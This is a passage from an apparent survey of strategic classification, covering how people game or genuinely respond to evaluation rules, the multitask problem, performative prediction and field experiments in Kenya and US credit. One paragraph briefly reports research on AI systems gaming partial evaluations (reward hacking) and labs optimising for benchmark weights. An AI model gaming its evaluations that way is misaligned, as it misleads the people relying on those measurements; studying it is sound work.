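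A learner that can give different agents different rules could instead reward one agent for reading and another for writing, then combine their work. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, extend Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to designers who prompt several copies of one language model and merge the outputs. They prove that merging can produce outputs that no single reward function could get from one copy. A teacher can't do this, because each student needs to learn both skills and the whole class expects the same grading scheme.

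### One rule for people who differ

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers one agent, or many identical ones. Alon, Dobson and colleagues (2020), in *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms*, show how much changes when effort pays off differently for different people. Suppose a class has two types of student. An hour of studying adds 4 to the test score and *p* to the homework score for type A, and the reverse for type B. An hour of cheating adds 9 to the homework score for type A, and 9 to the test score for type B. The teacher could easily deal with either type alone, by grading type A only on the test and type B only on homework. With both in the class, the result depends on *p*:

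- If *p* = 6, equal weights work. Studying adds 10 to the sum of the two scores and cheating adds 9.
- If *p* = 4, no linear rule works. Type A will study only if homework counts for at most four-ninths of the grade, and type B only if the test does, which leaves a ninth of the grade unassigned. But the teacher can grade students on the lower of their two scores. Cheating raises only one score, so it doesn't help.
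- If *p* = 1, no monotone rule works. An honest type B student gets 1 on the test and 4 on homework. A type A student who splits the hour between studying and cheating gets 2 and 5, which is better on both. Type B students can outdo honest type A students in the same way. To keep everyone honest, each type's honest work would have to earn more than the other's.

The last case leads to a general test. In this test, an arrow runs from one type of agent to another if the first could use undesirable actions to match the second's honest results on every feature. A monotone rule can keep everyone honest only if there is no circle of arrows in which at least one imitator does strictly better than the person imitated. When there is no such circle, Alon and colleagues construct a rule that works by ranking the types so that nobody scores lower than someone they could imitate. Some people therefore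 get higher scores because they could otherwise have faked someone else's, and a teacher would find that hard to justify to a class.

Linear rules can do far worse than other monotone rules here. Alon and colleagues give examples with any number of types in which a nonlinear rule induces everyone to make the desired effort and a linear rule can induce only one type. On the other hand, good linear rules can be easier to find:

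| Goal | Any monotone rule | Linear rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows one given division of effort | Efficient | Efficient |
| Everyone uses only desirable actions | Efficient for a fixed number of features, otherwise NP-complete | Efficient for a fixed number of features, otherwise NP-complete |
| As many people as possible do either | NP-complete, even with two features | Efficient for a fixed number of features, otherwise NP-complete |

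*Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) studies people who start with different features but all need the same effort per unit of change. Quality is a weighted sum of all the features, including some hidden from the learner. The learner is given the weights, and its objective is the highest average quality across everyone, accepted or rejected, after they respond.

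The best linear rule is a projection of the true quality weights onto the visible features. Suppose quality depends on understanding, essay skill and persistence in the ratio 3 : 4 : 12, and the learner sees only the first two. It should weight them 3 : 4, whatever the mix of people. A rule built for prediction might give essays more weight as a proxy for persistence, but that would only draw effort away from understanding. The theorem is useful mainly for the direction of people's effort, because the amount it predicts is unrealistic. When both the score and the cost rise linearly, people either make no change or keep improving without limit.

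With a pass mark, only people close enough to reach it improve, so the learner also needs to know where people start. Suppose two visible skills matter equally. Everyone starts at zero in the first, and their levels in the second are spread evenly over a range 20 times as wide as the furthest anyone will move. The projection gives the skills equal weight, so only the few people just below the pass mark respond. If the learner instead ignores the second skill and sets the pass mark for the first as high as people will go, everyone improves by the maximum and the average gain is 20 times as large.

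Finding the best threshold rule is hard, so Haghtalab and colleagues look for rules guaranteed to achieve some fraction of the best possible gain. If the learner keeps the projected weights and adjusts only the pass mark, that fraction is at least 1/(4*rc*), where *r* is the radius of the region that contains everyone's features and *c* is the cost per unit of change. In the example, this is only a fortieth. A more elaborate algorithm gets close to a quarter of the best gain by searching for places where many people are just short of a possible pass mark. It assumes some random noise in the features and a tool for finding these crowds. Finding them is hard in the worst case, but existing tools tend to do it well in practice. With either method, average quality can rise while people far below the pass mark gain nothing, which matters for fairness if they mostly belong to one group.

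### Effort that carries over

All of these models have a single round, so they don't account for knowledge lasting longer than copied answers. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) extends the classroom example, in which each shortcut adds 3 and no monotone rule can make studying the best choice, to several rounds. What a student learns in one round counts in all later ones.

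In an example with three equally weighted rounds, an hour of studying adds 1 to the grade in the current round and in every later one, while an hour of cheating adds 1.5 once. Studying is worth 3 in the first round and 2 in the second, so the student studies in both. In the last round it is worth only 1, so the student cheats. A longer course therefore leads the student to study more, but the student still has a reason to cheat at the end. If students forget some of what they learn, they have a reason to cheat earlier. For example, if they forget two thirds of it after the round in which they learn it and keep the rest, studying is worth more than cheating only if at least two more rounds follow.

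Harris and colleagues prove that linear rules, which may differ from round to round, can still induce any effort that monotone rules can. They assume that students care about later grades as much as the current one, and that the effects of good effort last longer than those of bad effort. The second assumption may fail, since a student who collects old exam answers may be able to use them every year.

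Repeated evaluation doesn't help if gaming is easy enough. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies systems in which people move up or down through a series of levels, each with its own threshold. When gaming takes less than a certain fraction of the effort that honest improvement takes, no sequence of thresholds gets anyone to improve. That fraction was 28% with the settings used in one of the paper's simulations.

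### The multitask problem

Economists have long studied a problem similar to the teacher's. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed an employee who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If pay depends on the tasks that are easy to measure, the employee neglects the rest. This is the multitask principal-agent problem, where the principal is the employer. How much the employee neglects the other tasks depends on how the tasks interact. Tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on another harder, and complements if it makes further effort easier.

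The models differ in ways that affect the advice. Holmström and Milgrom's employee dislikes risk, and the employer's measurements are noisy, so tying pay closely to them exposes the employee to risk. Linear pay is optimal in their model under a particular form of risk aversion. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model has neither noise nor risk, and its linear rules come from the substitution argument. Pay costs the employer money, whereas a teacher can give high marks for free. Alon and colleagues point out that an employer therefore has to find the cheapest way to induce an action, while a teacher only needs to know whether a way exists.

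Another difference is that an employer can weaken all incentives at once, for example by paying a flat wage, so that the employee has less reason to neglect what nobody measures. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, halving every weight wouldn't change the student's choice, because the student always spends the whole hour trying to raise the grade. Their model therefore can't show whether a school would reduce cheating by making its tests matter less, which is an obvious thing to try when the shortcuts are so effective that no weighting can discourage them.

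Recent work applies the multitask problem to AI developers and systems. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), an AI lab decides how to improve its model, given the weights that a benchmark puts on different test items. The lab puts more effort into an activity that raises scores on heavily weighted items and costs little. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) derives Holmström and Milgrom's result for AI systems. When an evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter, the system puts less effort into the rest than would be ideal.

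### Who decides, and what they have to know

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the learner decides which effort is desirable, and this may differ from improvement as defined earlier. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* gives the example of a doctor who wants patients to reduce their risk of heart disease. A better diet and cholesterol-lowering drugs both reduce the risk, so neither is gaming. The doctor may still prefer that patients change their diet, though some patients might reasonably disagree.

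Teachers and testing authorities can disagree in the same way. The education researcher Daniel Koretz lists seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes testing want three of them: working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. Cheating is clearly bad. The other three, reallocation, alignment and coaching, are harder to judge. For example, moving lessons from untested topics to tested ones could be a waste or what the authority intended.

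A learner can also encourage harmful behaviour without meaning to. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks on a tool that predicts risks to children partly from a family's use of public services. Eubanks argues that families may give up food stamps or public housing to avoid looking risky. The agency could use the substitution test to check whether another rule would avoid this, but only if it had thought to list going without help as undesirable. The test does not consider the agent's welfare, and it works just as well for a learner with bad aims.

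The learner also has to know how much each kind of effort raises each feature. Suppose the teacher in the original classroom believes that both shortcuts add 1.5 and chooses equal weights, but an hour of cheating on the test really adds 2.2. Cheating then adds 1.1 to the grade and studying adds 1, so the student spends the whole hour cheating. Studying would win if the test counted for 40% of the grade, but the teacher has no reason to look for a better rule. If cheating on the test adds 4, the test can count for at most 25% of the grade and homework still for at most two-thirds. Those shares add up to less than the whole grade, so no weighting leads the student to study.

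One approach is to learn from how people respond. *Watch and Learn* (2015) considers a principal who doesn't know how burdensome the agent finds effort and finds out by offering different contracts and observing the results. The method assumes that each additional bit of effort is more burdensome than the last, so that a small change in the contract leads to a small change in behaviour. This isn't true of the classroom with linear returns. As the weight on the test rises, the student studies exactly as before until the weight passes the critical point, then switches entirely to cheating. A teacher who tried a few small changes could see no effect and conclude that the weights don't matter.

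## Can a learner find a good rule when the labels depend on the rule?

A bank with records of past loans knows who repaid, but those borrowers were responding to an old rule. If the bank publishes a new rule, some applicants will pay off debts or take a second job, and some of them will repay loans they would otherwise have defaulted on. Their new labels don't exist until the bank uses the rule. A different rule would lead different people to change and produce different labels, so the bank can't compare two rules by counting mistakes on the same past cases.

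Ordinary machine learning depends on that comparison. Its basic method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on past cases. Lenders also don't learn whether the applicants they reject would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the two problems together.

### Training against gaming alone

If every response is manipulation, the past labels stay correct and the learner only has to predict the new features. For each candidate rule, strategic empirical risk minimisation computes how everyone in the past data would respond and measures the strategic error against their old labels.

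Finding the best rule is difficult because training usually proceeds by small adjustments that reduce the error, and a small change in a threshold may have no effect on a person's decision or may make them give up altogether. Sagi Levanon and Nir Rosenfeld's *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) replaced this jump with a smooth approximation that standard training methods can handle. Their later method for linear rules is simpler. If the effort or expense of a change is proportional to straight-line distance, the most it is worth raising a score is the same for everyone. The version that Shrivastava and colleagues tested therefore adds this amount to every score during training.

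In the earlier example, where people can raise their scores by 0.2, training treats someone at 0.5 as if they had 0.7 but labels them "unqualified". This is right if the change is cosmetic. If the improvement is real, a threshold of 0.6 would make this person qualified, but training would still count accepting them as a mistake.

### Rejecting doubtful cases

Attias and colleagues assume the opposite, that every change is real. The same unknown true rule determines who is qualified before and after people change their features. The learner then needs no new labels if it accepts only features known to be safe.

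Suppose the true cutoff is 0.6 and people can raise their scores by 0.2. The learner doesn't know the cutoff, but it has 20 past cases with scores drawn evenly from 0 to 1. It sets the threshold at the lowest score of any qualified past case. That threshold is at least 0.6, so everyone who reaches it is qualified. If it is also no higher than 0.8, every qualified person can reach it, and the rule makes no mistakes. The rule can make mistakes only if none of the 20 cases lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and the probability of that is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If people couldn't raise their scores, the same method would wrongly reject about 5% of the population on average.

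In the standard theory, a learner needs at least about 1/*ε* examples to bring its error down to *ε*, and the error never reaches zero. Attias and colleagues prove that when scores are evenly spread and people can improve by *r*, the same number of examples brings the error down to *ε* − *r*, or to zero if *r* is at least *ε*.

The method also works with several features. Suppose people are qualified if each of their features lies within some unknown range, so the qualified region is a box. The learner draws the smallest box that contains every qualified past case. The true box also contains those cases, so it contains the learner's box, and everyone inside the learner's box is qualified. Attias and colleagues extend this to every learnable family of rules in which the overlap of any two rules is also in the family. For these families, the learner can make its error arbitrarily small, whatever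 changes people can make.

Other families can be harder to learn when people respond to the rule. Suppose qualified scores run from 0.25 to 0.75, except for one bad score somewhere in between. People inside this range can't change their scores, while people outside it can move to any score. If people couldn't respond, a learner could ignore the bad score, since almost nobody has it. But if a published rule accepts it, the half of the population outside the range might all move there. (Attias and colleagues assume that people who can choose among accepted scores pick the one that is worst for the learner.) The learner can avoid much of this risk only by rejecting many qualified people. Its expected error is at least 25% however many past cases it has, because those cases almost certainly don't include the bad score.

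Sharma and Sun identify exactly which families of rules are learnable whatever changes people can make. The family must be learnable in the ordinary sense, and for any set of past cases with at least one unqualified person, it must contain a most cautious rule, one that fits the cases and accepts only people whom every other fitting rule also accepts. They also study a learner that isn't restricted to a family and memorises instead, accepting only people whose features exactly match those of a qualified past case. This learner would be useless if people couldn't change their features, but it works if everyone can move some distance in any direction and the past cases cover the population densely enough.

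All of this assumes that past labels are correct. Sharma and Sun describe a weak student who studied a small part of the syllabus and passed because the questions happened to come from it. With such errors, the lowest score labelled qualified is no longer a safe threshold. For linear rules, under conditions on the noise and the population, they still construct a classifier that matches the best achievable error. They also consider learners that judge people one after another, where more and more people may exploit a mistaken acceptance. Cautious versions of majority voting among rules keep the number of mistakes close to the minimum.

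In 2025 Attias and colleagues trained neural networks to treat wrongful acceptance as worse than wrongful rejection, then tested them on three real datasets and a synthetic one, with simulated responses. These networks tended to make more errors at first, but their errors fell quickly as people became able to improve more, in some cases to zero. Raising the penalty for wrongful acceptance worked better than requiring an estimated probability of 0.9 for acceptance.

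Later tests by Shrivastava and colleagues showed that a classifier can be too cautious. On HELOC, a credit dataset, no applicant's estimated probability was above 0.864, so a cutoff of 0.9 accepted nobody and gave nobody a target they could reach. The researchers had to lower the cutoff to 0.8. Attias and colleagues' theory assumes that some features guarantee qualification, but in lending even the best applicants sometimes default.

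Even a cautious rule that makes no errors may leave out people who could have become qualified. Attias and colleagues therefore also measure the share of people who would have a chance to improve under the true standard but have none under the rule. They prove that a learner with enough examples can bring both this share and the error to zero in a model where people move between a finite number of neighbouring profiles.

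### Predicting the labels a rule will produce

Shrivastava and colleagues drop the assumption of certainty and estimate how likely people are to be qualified after they respond. An earlier approach, Chen, Wang and Liu's *Learning to Incentivize Improvements from Strategic Agents* (2023), also trains classifiers to encourage real change, but the learner has to know in advance which features people can truly improve. Shrivastava and colleagues instead apply one outcome law to everybody, before and after they respond. They make two main assumptions:

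- The probability of being qualified depends on a weighted sum of the features. No weight is negative, and a higher sum never lowers the probability.
- Raising feature *j* costs *α<sub>j</sub>* per unit, and lowering a feature is free.

Take a linear rule that accepts people if their score, a weighted sum of features with weights *w<sub>j</sub>*, is at least *b*. Spending one unit on feature *j* raises the score by *w<sub>j</sub>*/*α<sub>j</sub>*, so everyone who responds puts all their effort into the feature with the highest ratio. With *β* as the benefit of acceptance, the most that anyone will raise their score is

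*S* = *β* max<sub>j</sub> (*w<sub>j</sub>*/*α<sub>j</sub>*).

People with scores from *b* − *S* up to *b* raise them to exactly *b*, and everyone else's score stays the same. Suppose a rule gives schooling a weight of 3 and working hours a weight of 1, while a unit of schooling costs 2 and a unit of hours costs 0.5. Schooling then adds 1.5 to the score per unit of cost and hours add 2, so people work longer hours even though the rule gives schooling more weight.

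This response determines the rule's improvement error, which has three parts: qualified people who score too low to respond, people who move to the threshold but are still unqualified, and unqualified people who were above it from the start. Suppose starting scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and people can raise them by 0.2. The probability of being qualified follows an S-shaped curve that passes through 27% at a score of 0.5, 50% at 0.6, 73% at 0.7 and 88% at 0.8. About 40% of people are qualified before anyone responds. The results are then:

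| Threshold | Improvement error | Qualified afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (ignores responses) | 18.0% | 44.5% |
| 0.7 | 11.4% | 44.8% |
| 0.77 (fewest errors) | 10.1% | 43.9% |
| 0.8 (assumes all gaming) | 10.4% | 43.4% |

The most accurate threshold again lies between the naive one and the manipulation-proof one, and it is higher than the threshold that would leave the most people qualified.

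The learner doesn't know the curve in practice, so their algorithm estimates it:

1. Set aside part of the past data and use it to estimate the outcome law.
2. Start with some linear rule and calculate how each person in the remaining training data would respond to it.
3. Give each unqualified person a probability of becoming qualified. If the estimated law gives *p* for their old features and *p′* for their new ones, this probability is (*p′* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). Qualified people stay qualified.
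4. Measure the rule's error with these probabilities in place of the old labels.
5. Adjust the rule slightly to reduce the error, allowing for the way the adjustment itself changes people's responses and labels.
6. Repeat, and keep the version that does best on separate validation data.

For example, suppose a group's features give each person a 50% chance of being qualified, and the rule moves them to features that give a 70% chance. Each unqualified person becomes qualified with probability (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 40%. Half the group was already qualified and 40% of the other half becomes qualified, so the total is 70%, which matches their new features.

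The number of examples the learner needs grows only in proportion to the number of features. But a poor estimate of the outcome law adds to the error, and the estimate must be accurate wherever people might move, including at combinations of features that nobody in the past data had.

Shrivastava and colleagues compared four methods by their improvement error:

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Anticipates gaming only | Rejects doubtful cases | Anticipates improvement |
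|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 40.6% | 19.5% | 36.1% | 6.4% |
| HELOC | 38.9% | 32.5% | 25.7% | 22.0% |
| Adult | 62.4% | 15.5% | 17.9% | 15.8% |
| Law School | 5.3% | 30.1% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Synthetic | 36.6% | 21.1% | 8.1% | 6.3% |

The largest gain on real data was on ACS Income, where the label is whether someone earns more than $50,000. The ordinary classifier led 4,091 of the 9,784 people in the test data to change their features, and 1,330 of them became qualified. The gaming-only method was so strict that only 794 people changed their features, and 725 of them became qualified. With the new algorithm, 2,640 people changed their features and 2,310 of them became qualified.

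On Adult, another income dataset, the new algorithm did no better than the gaming-only method, averaging 15.9% compared with 15.5% over three training runs.

Two of the worst errors in the table, 62.4% on Adult and 30.1% on Law School, are weak evidence about the methods themselves because they come from versions trained with extra weight on the rarer label. Without that weighting, both the ordinary classifier and the gaming-only method rejected everybody on Adult and accepted everybody on Law School, with errors of only 23.9% and 9.1%. Shrivastava and colleagues added the weighting to get rules that distinguished between people.

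A more serious limitation is that nobody in these datasets responded to a classifier. Shrivastava and colleagues simulated the responses, then drew the new labels from the same estimated outcome law that their algorithm uses in training. The comparison therefore shows how well the algorithm performs if the estimated law is right. On the synthetic data, where they knew the true law, using it instead of the estimate barely changed the expected error. But they had generated those data from a law of the form the algorithm assumes.

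Assuming that the law relating features to labels stays the same when people respond to the rule amounts to treating every feature as causal. In the ACS Income data, the features are age, working hours and schooling. The simulation assumes that people who work 60 hours a week because a rule rewards it are as likely to earn more than $50,000 as similar people who already worked those hours. It also lets people raise their age in response to the rule. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can't be tested with data from before deployment.

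A learner that can't estimate the outcome law well can use the manipulation-proof threshold instead. This threshold is at least as accurate as the naive one, whether the changes are cosmetic or follow the outcome law. In the example with the S-shaped curve, its error is only 0.3 percentage points above the minimum, but it leaves slightly fewer people qualified than any other threshold in the table.

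### When people can both game and improve

Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022), in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, let the same action be real for one person and cosmetic for another. The learner has a list of possible criteria and accepts anyone who meets at least one of those it publishes. Each person picks the cheapest criterion available to them. Suppose a bank considers three criteria, and three unqualified applicants have these options:

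| Applicant | Unused credit cards | Budgeting course | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Cost 1, cosmetic | Cost 2, real | Out of reach |
| Ben | Out of reach | Cost 2, cosmetic | Cost 1, real |
| Carl | Out of reach | Out of reach | Cost 1, cosmetic |

Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm starts with every criterion, deletes any that somebody uses for gaming, and repeats until nobody games. If only Ann and Ben apply, Ann opens credit cards, so the bank deletes the credit card criterion. Ann then takes the course and learns from it, Ben saves, and both become qualified. Deleting a criterion can also create gaming. If the bank deleted the savings criterion too, Ben would sit through the course without learning anything.

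They prove that this procedure correctly accepts as many people as possible without wrongly accepting anyone. The algorithm never deletes a criterion from a set that nobody would game. If gaming one of those criteria were someone's easiest option in a longer list containing the set, it would also be their easiest option in the set alone, which contradicts the assumption that nobody would game it.

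Insisting on no wrongful acceptances can also prevent correct ones, though. If Carl applies too, he borrows money to make his savings look larger, and the bank deletes the savings criterion. Ben then switches to the course, which the bank also deletes, and no criteria remain. If the bank had tolerated one bad loan, it could have kept the course and savings criteria and made two good loans.

Finding the best set of criteria with a limited number of wrongful acceptances is NP-hard. Suppose each criterion leads a different person, and only that person, to game it. Allowing *k* wrongful acceptances then means choosing the *k* criteria that together help the most other people, which is a classic NP-hard problem. Even if no wrongful acceptances are allowed, the problem is NP-hard when the learner can place criteria anywhere in the feature space instead of choosing from a list.

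The learner can also find a good rule without knowing people's options in advance. It publishes all the criteria, observes which ones people choose, and tests whether those people are qualified. Whenever it finds someone gaming, it deletes the criterion they used and starts again with a new group. With ten criteria, groups of 106 people and at most 1,060 people in total are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the final rule wrongly accepts no more than 5% of the population and that its share of correct acceptances is within five percentage points of the best achievable without gaming. A school could use final exams as the test, but a lender might wait years to see who repays, and would lose money on the people who gamed its rule in the meantime.

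### Retraining until the rule settles

A learner that can't predict people's responses can publish a rule, collect new data, train again, and repeat. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse this process for any prediction that affects what it predicts. Write *θ* for a rule, *D(θ)* for the data that appear once the learner uses it, and *ℓ(Z; θ)* for the rule's loss on a case *Z*. Each round of retraining picks the rule that would have done best on the latest data:

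*θ<sub>t+1</sub>* = the *θ* that minimises E[*ℓ(Z; θ)*], with *Z* drawn from *D(θ<sub>t</sub>)*.

A rule is stable if retraining returns the same rule, and optimal if it has the lowest loss when each rule is judged on the data it produces. Retraining treats the latest data as fixed, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues' algorithm accounts for how each adjustment would change the data.

Podimata notes that the models discussed so far start from people's costs and benefits, while performative prediction assumes that the data respond smoothly. If a small change in the rule never shifts the data much, and the loss is smooth and curved strongly enough, retraining converges to a single stable rule. The later review *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the exact condition as *ε* < *γ*/*L*. Here *ε* is the furthest the data can shift per unit of change in the rule, *γ* is the minimum curvature of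 the loss, and *L* measures how abruptly the loss's slope can change. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that under similar conditions every stable rule is close to every optimal one.

An example adapted from the paper shows that close doesn't mean identical. A bank has equal numbers of safer and riskier applicants. If it charged everyone the same interest, 70% of the safer group and 30% of the riskier group would repay. But the bank charges more when it expects default, and higher interest makes default more likely. Suppose that when the bank predicts repayment rates of 50% plus or minus *θ* for the safer and riskier groups, the actual rates are 50% plus or minus (20% + 0.2*θ*).

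The bank first predicts that 30% of the riskier group will repay, and 26% do. It retrains and predicts 26%, and 25.2% repay. The prediction settles at 25%, which matches the actual repayment rate. Yet the bank could reduce its average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183 by predicting 17%, even though 23% would then repay. The lower prediction is less accurate about the repayment rate, but it widens the gap in repayment between the two groups, so individual outcomes become easier to predict. The optimal rule here (predicting 17%) causes more defaults among riskier applicants than the stable one (predicting 25%), and both cause more than equal interest rates would.

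Retraining may also converge when a rule strongly influences outcomes. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers outcomes that depend partly on a quality the rule can't affect and partly on the prediction itself, as when a video platform promotes the videos it expects people to watch. Suppose each extra minute of predicted watch time adds two minutes of actual watch time. Ordinary retraining doubles any deviation from equilibrium in each round. Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions, and a penalty weight of 4 shrinks the deviation to 2 ÷ (1 + 4) = 40% of its size in each round. The predictions end up proportional to the videos' quality, so they rank the videos correctly, though the penalty distorts their level.

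These results don't carry over easily to accept-or-reject rules. Hardt assumes that a rule never empties any part of the range of features, but a published threshold empties the part just below it when everyone there moves up. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that thresholds often make the data change abruptly, and gives a case where an optimal rule exists but no stable one does.

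For example, suppose a school tutors its students only if it predicts that fewer than half will pass, and every student passes with tutoring and fails without it. If the school predicts that everyone will fail, it tutors everyone and they all pass. After retraining, it predicts that everyone will pass, so it tutors nobody and everyone fails, and the cycle repeats. The prediction with the lowest squared error is that exactly half will pass, but the school then tutors nobody and every student fails.

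The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there can be several stable rules. Retraining can settle on a poor one. This can happen in the earlier example, with a true cutoff of 0.6, a reach of 0.2 and evenly spread scores, if people only game. A bank starts with a threshold of 0.6 and raises it a little whenever the latest data show that a slightly higher one would have made fewer mistakes. At 0.6, everyone who moved to the threshold is unqualified, so the bank raises it, and most of them move up to the new threshold. At 0.7, only half of those at the threshold are unqualified. A slightly higher threshold would have rejected everyone there and made just as many mistakes, so the bank stops at 0.7 and wrongly accepts 10% of the population. A threshold of 0.8 would avoid all of these mistakes, but the latest data don't show this.

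If the changes are real, every threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 produces no errors and is therefore stable, so a bank that starts at 0.8 can retrain forever without finding a reason to lower its threshold.

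## Do people respond the way the models assume?

People clustered at the retraining bank's threshold because everyone who could profitably reach it moved exactly that far. Podimata notes that the vast majority of the literature assumes this kind of best response. Plenty of evidence shows that people respond in some way. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, cite studies of gaming in New York high school exams, in Chinese pollution monitoring and among Chilean fish vendors. But they knew of no one who had trained a rule to anticipate gaming and tested it on real people, so they ran such a test themselves.

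### A phone app in Nairobi

Their experiment imitated digital credit, in which lenders use machine learning to turn an applicant's phone records into a credit score. A 2018 estimate put the share of Kenyan adults with such a loan outstanding at 27%. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what an app inferred about them. In 2019 and January 2020, 1,557 adults in Nairobi took part. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones, and it gave them three kinds of week:

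1. In control weeks, pay didn't depend on phone use, so the app recorded people's natural behaviour.
2. In other weeks, the app offered each person a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (12 US cents) for every incoming call. The change from natural behaviour showed how costly that behaviour was to manipulate.
3. In the final weeks, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had, for example, a high income. Chance determined whether they faced an ordinary rule or a robust one that anticipated manipulation, and whether they saw the formula.

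The researchers assumed that costs are quadratic, so each extra unit of change costs more than the last. If changing a behaviour by *Δ* costs ½*cΔ*² and each unit earns *β*, the best response is *Δ* = *β*/*c*, so doubling the reward doubles the change. They estimated *c* at 0.035 for sending a text, so a reward of one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week. For making a call, they estimated *c* at 0.48, so the same reward should produce about two extra calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones because they depend on somebody else.

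People responded roughly in proportion to the reward, as this cost function implies, but they reacted less to penalties. They also differed a great deal in gaming ability. Someone at the 90th percentile found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

These differences are what make manipulation harmful to prediction. If everybody sent 20 extra texts, the learner could subtract 20. If some people send 10 and others 30, the number of texts says less about who they are. The robust rule therefore tends to put less weight on behaviours that are easy to change. For income, the two rules paid these amounts, in cents per action:

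| Behaviour | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Making a call | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Sending a text | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Receiving a text | +0.065 | 0 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

To compare the rules, the researchers measured the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what a rule paid people and what it would have paid had it known their true characteristics. Averaged over all the characteristics they tried, the errors were:

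| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| People knew only what the app was guessing | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| People saw the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| The model's forecast for people who saw the formula | $7.78 | $4.02 |

When people saw the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower (p = 0.021). For income alone it was 5% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495), since fewer than 100 people faced each version. The 11% may also be higher than a typical learner could expect, because Björkegren and colleagues chose characteristics partly for having two rules that differed enough to compare (2026 appendix). Neither rule could predict income well, because phone use explained only about 3% of its variation.

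The last row of the table tests the best-response assumption most directly. The model correctly predicted which rule would do better, but it greatly overestimated how much disclosure would raise the ordinary rule's error. It predicted an increase of more than $4, and the actual increase was less than $1. The forecast for the robust rule was much closer, perhaps because that rule gave people less to exploit. In a survey, 171 experts and online workers also generally overestimated how easy phone behaviour was to manipulate, and their estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

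Among people who saw the formula, about 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, although only 17% were both in that direction and statistically significant. People who knew only what the app was trying to guess had a reason to manipulate it but didn't know how, and 61% of their changes were in the wrong direction.

Björkegren and colleagues also used their cost estimates to simulate two common remedies. Leaving out the most manipulable features discarded useful information and did worse than the robust rule. Repeated retraining nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. The simulations assume the same cost model that overestimated the damage to the ordinary rule.

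The experiment leaves two assumptions of the earlier models untested. Pay rose gradually with each call or text, so the experiment can't show whether people stop exactly at a threshold. The labels were also mostly traits measured at the start, such as income or performance on an intelligence test. Every response therefore counted as manipulation, and nobody could earn money by acquiring the trait itself.

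### Borrowers who see their scores

To find genuine change, researchers have to follow the label as well as the features. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) came close to doing this in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, a field experiment with more than 400,000 US student loan borrowers. FICO scores summarise people's credit histories, and many American lenders use them to decide who gets a loan. The researchers randomly chose some borrowers to receive regular messages telling them they could view their score.

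These borrowers made fewer late payments than the others, and their scores rose, though by less than a point on average. In a follow-up survey they were less likely to overestimate their scores, which suggests the messages corrected some over-optimism.

Paying on time raises a person's score, but it is also what lenders want the score to predict, so fewer late payments are evidence of improvement, unlike extra text messages. The result also counts against the standard game's assumption that people already know their own features and the rule. If they did, a reminder to look at their score would change nothing.

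Both groups in the experiment, however, faced the same scoring formula, so the results don't show whether a different formula would have led more people to repay. To choose between two thresholds, a learner would need an experiment that applied each to different people and counted how many became qualified. Neither the Kenyan experiment nor the FICO one did this. The large improvements that Shrivastava and colleagues reported, like those of Attias and colleagues, came from simulated responses on existing datasets. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) describe simulation as the usual way to test work on strategic classification and consider it an open question how well the best-response model fits reality.

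### Misreading a published rule

People may respond badly even when they can see the rule. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 online participants in the United States to advise a relative on a college application. The relative had 10 hours to divide among parts of the application, such as a résumé and a cover letter, and a bar chart showed how much weight an admissions algorithm gave to each. The first four hours on any part added 5 points each to its score, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1. Each participant saw one of four versions:

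| Version | Participants | Found a best division |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the weights were unequal, people spent too little time on the most important part, by an average of 2.1 hours with two parts and 4.1 hours with four. In the version with four unequally weighted parts, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the least important part when they should have spent none.

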